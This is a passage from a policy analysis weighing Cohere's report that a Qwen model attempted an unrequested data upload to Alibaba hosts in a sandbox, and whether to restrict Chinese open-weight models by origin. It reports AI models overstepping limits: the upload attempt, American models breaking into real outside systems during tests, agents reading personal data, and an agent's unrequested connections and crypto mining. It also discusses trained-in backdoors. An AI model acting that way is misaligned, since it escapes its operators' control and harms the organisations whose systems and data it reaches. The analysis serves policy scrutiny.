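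Several facts count in Cohere's favour. It reported the low rate and the clean re-run, which both make the incident look less alarming. It also wrote that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. When developers asked for evidence, it released the trace and the script on Monday evening, the day of the post. Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch, "I'm not asking for full regulation of these open weights models." *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that three months earlier Cohere had signed a letter supporting open-weight models, written by Jensen Huang of NVIDIA.

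Given the letter, it is unlikely that Cohere wants to end open weights. But the letter isn't evidence against Cohere wanting restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which would help the company more than a general ban. Zhang's statement is also compatible with wanting such restrictions, since he ruled out only "full" regulation.

### Which claims depend on Cohere's word

A commercial interest can influence which model a company tests, which results it publishes and how it describes them, but it has much less influence on results that a rival can reproduce.

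| Claim | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The recorded output is plausible for this model | Compute the token probabilities from the public weights |
| Prefilled commands often lead to Alibaba hosts | Run Cohere's script |
| Qwen3.8 models invent web addresses | Repeat the experiments that other groups have already done |
| The upload came in a run without prefilling | Only with Cohere's full logs |
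| Attempts occur in fewer than one call in 100,000 | With Cohere's logs, or a very large independent test |
| The same prompt later produced a correct rule | Only with Cohere's logs |

The claims that made the news are mostly in the lower half. Nobody has contradicted them, but Cohere could remove much of the doubt by publishing its number of calls and the rest of the run.

A government doesn't have to wait for that. The chairs write in their foreword that NIST, the US standards agency, has already assessed the hacking abilities of a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. An agency with that ability could also run Flash-Next alongside an American model through a few hundred thousand calls in a sealed sandbox.

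The policy question doesn't depend on these measurements. Researchers had shown years earlier that a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model, so a restriction that covered the app but not the weights would have had the same gap even if Cohere had never run its test.

### Country of origin as a test

Supporters of origin-based rules can point out that Alibaba has to obey Chinese law, and that the Chinese authorities could order it to alter a model or hand over data from its servers. An American agency has no comparable power over Alibaba and can't inspect how it trained Qwen. Since no test can rule out a planted backdoor, a government can reasonably consider who could have ordered one.

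A model's origin also matters if nobody planted anything in it. A model that practised on Alibaba's servers is likely to write Alibaba addresses by mistake, and whatever it uploads there comes within reach of the Chinese authorities. An American model's stray upload would more often end up with an American cloud company. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues more broadly that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Chinese government leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". But Qwen's invented addresses belonged to many different companies, so the model's nationality is only a rough guide to where uploaded data would go.

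Opponents can point to American models that reached real outside systems in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into such systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported that agents from several providers had reached live systems at Indian organisations during tests and read personal data, according to Bot Mutiny, but it didn't name the providers.

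These incidents went further than the one in Cohere's sandbox, where nothing got out, and a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented any of the American companies' cases. They are less useful for comparing the models themselves, because security tests often ask a model to break into something. Those models may have pursued an assigned goal against the wrong target, whereas nobody had asked Qwen to upload anything.

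The three American companies acknowledged what had happened, while Alibaba had not publicly explained Cohere's finding by the end of October. That contrast supports the case for judging developers partly by where they are and whom they answer to. But Alibaba's researchers disclosed the ROME agent's unrequested connections and cryptocurrency mining in 2025, so Chinese developers don't always stay silent.

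An agent's access to tools and the network is a better test of the risk of an unwanted upload than its country of origin. A rule based on origin alone would forbid a Qwen model that summarises documents on a machine with no internet connection, but allow an American agent with a shell, real passwords and an open network. China's own agencies value open weights because they can run them offline on classified data without depending on a foreign provider, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

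Network limits don't prevent every risk, however. If a model working in a sandbox writes code with a hidden flaw, the flaw can still do harm once the agency installs that code on its public website. An agency therefore has more reason to care who trained a model that writes code, though it should review code from any model. The House chairs' waiver process could account for both risks, for example by granting waivers readily for offline work that only produces text for staff to read, and rarely for agents that write software or hold passwords.
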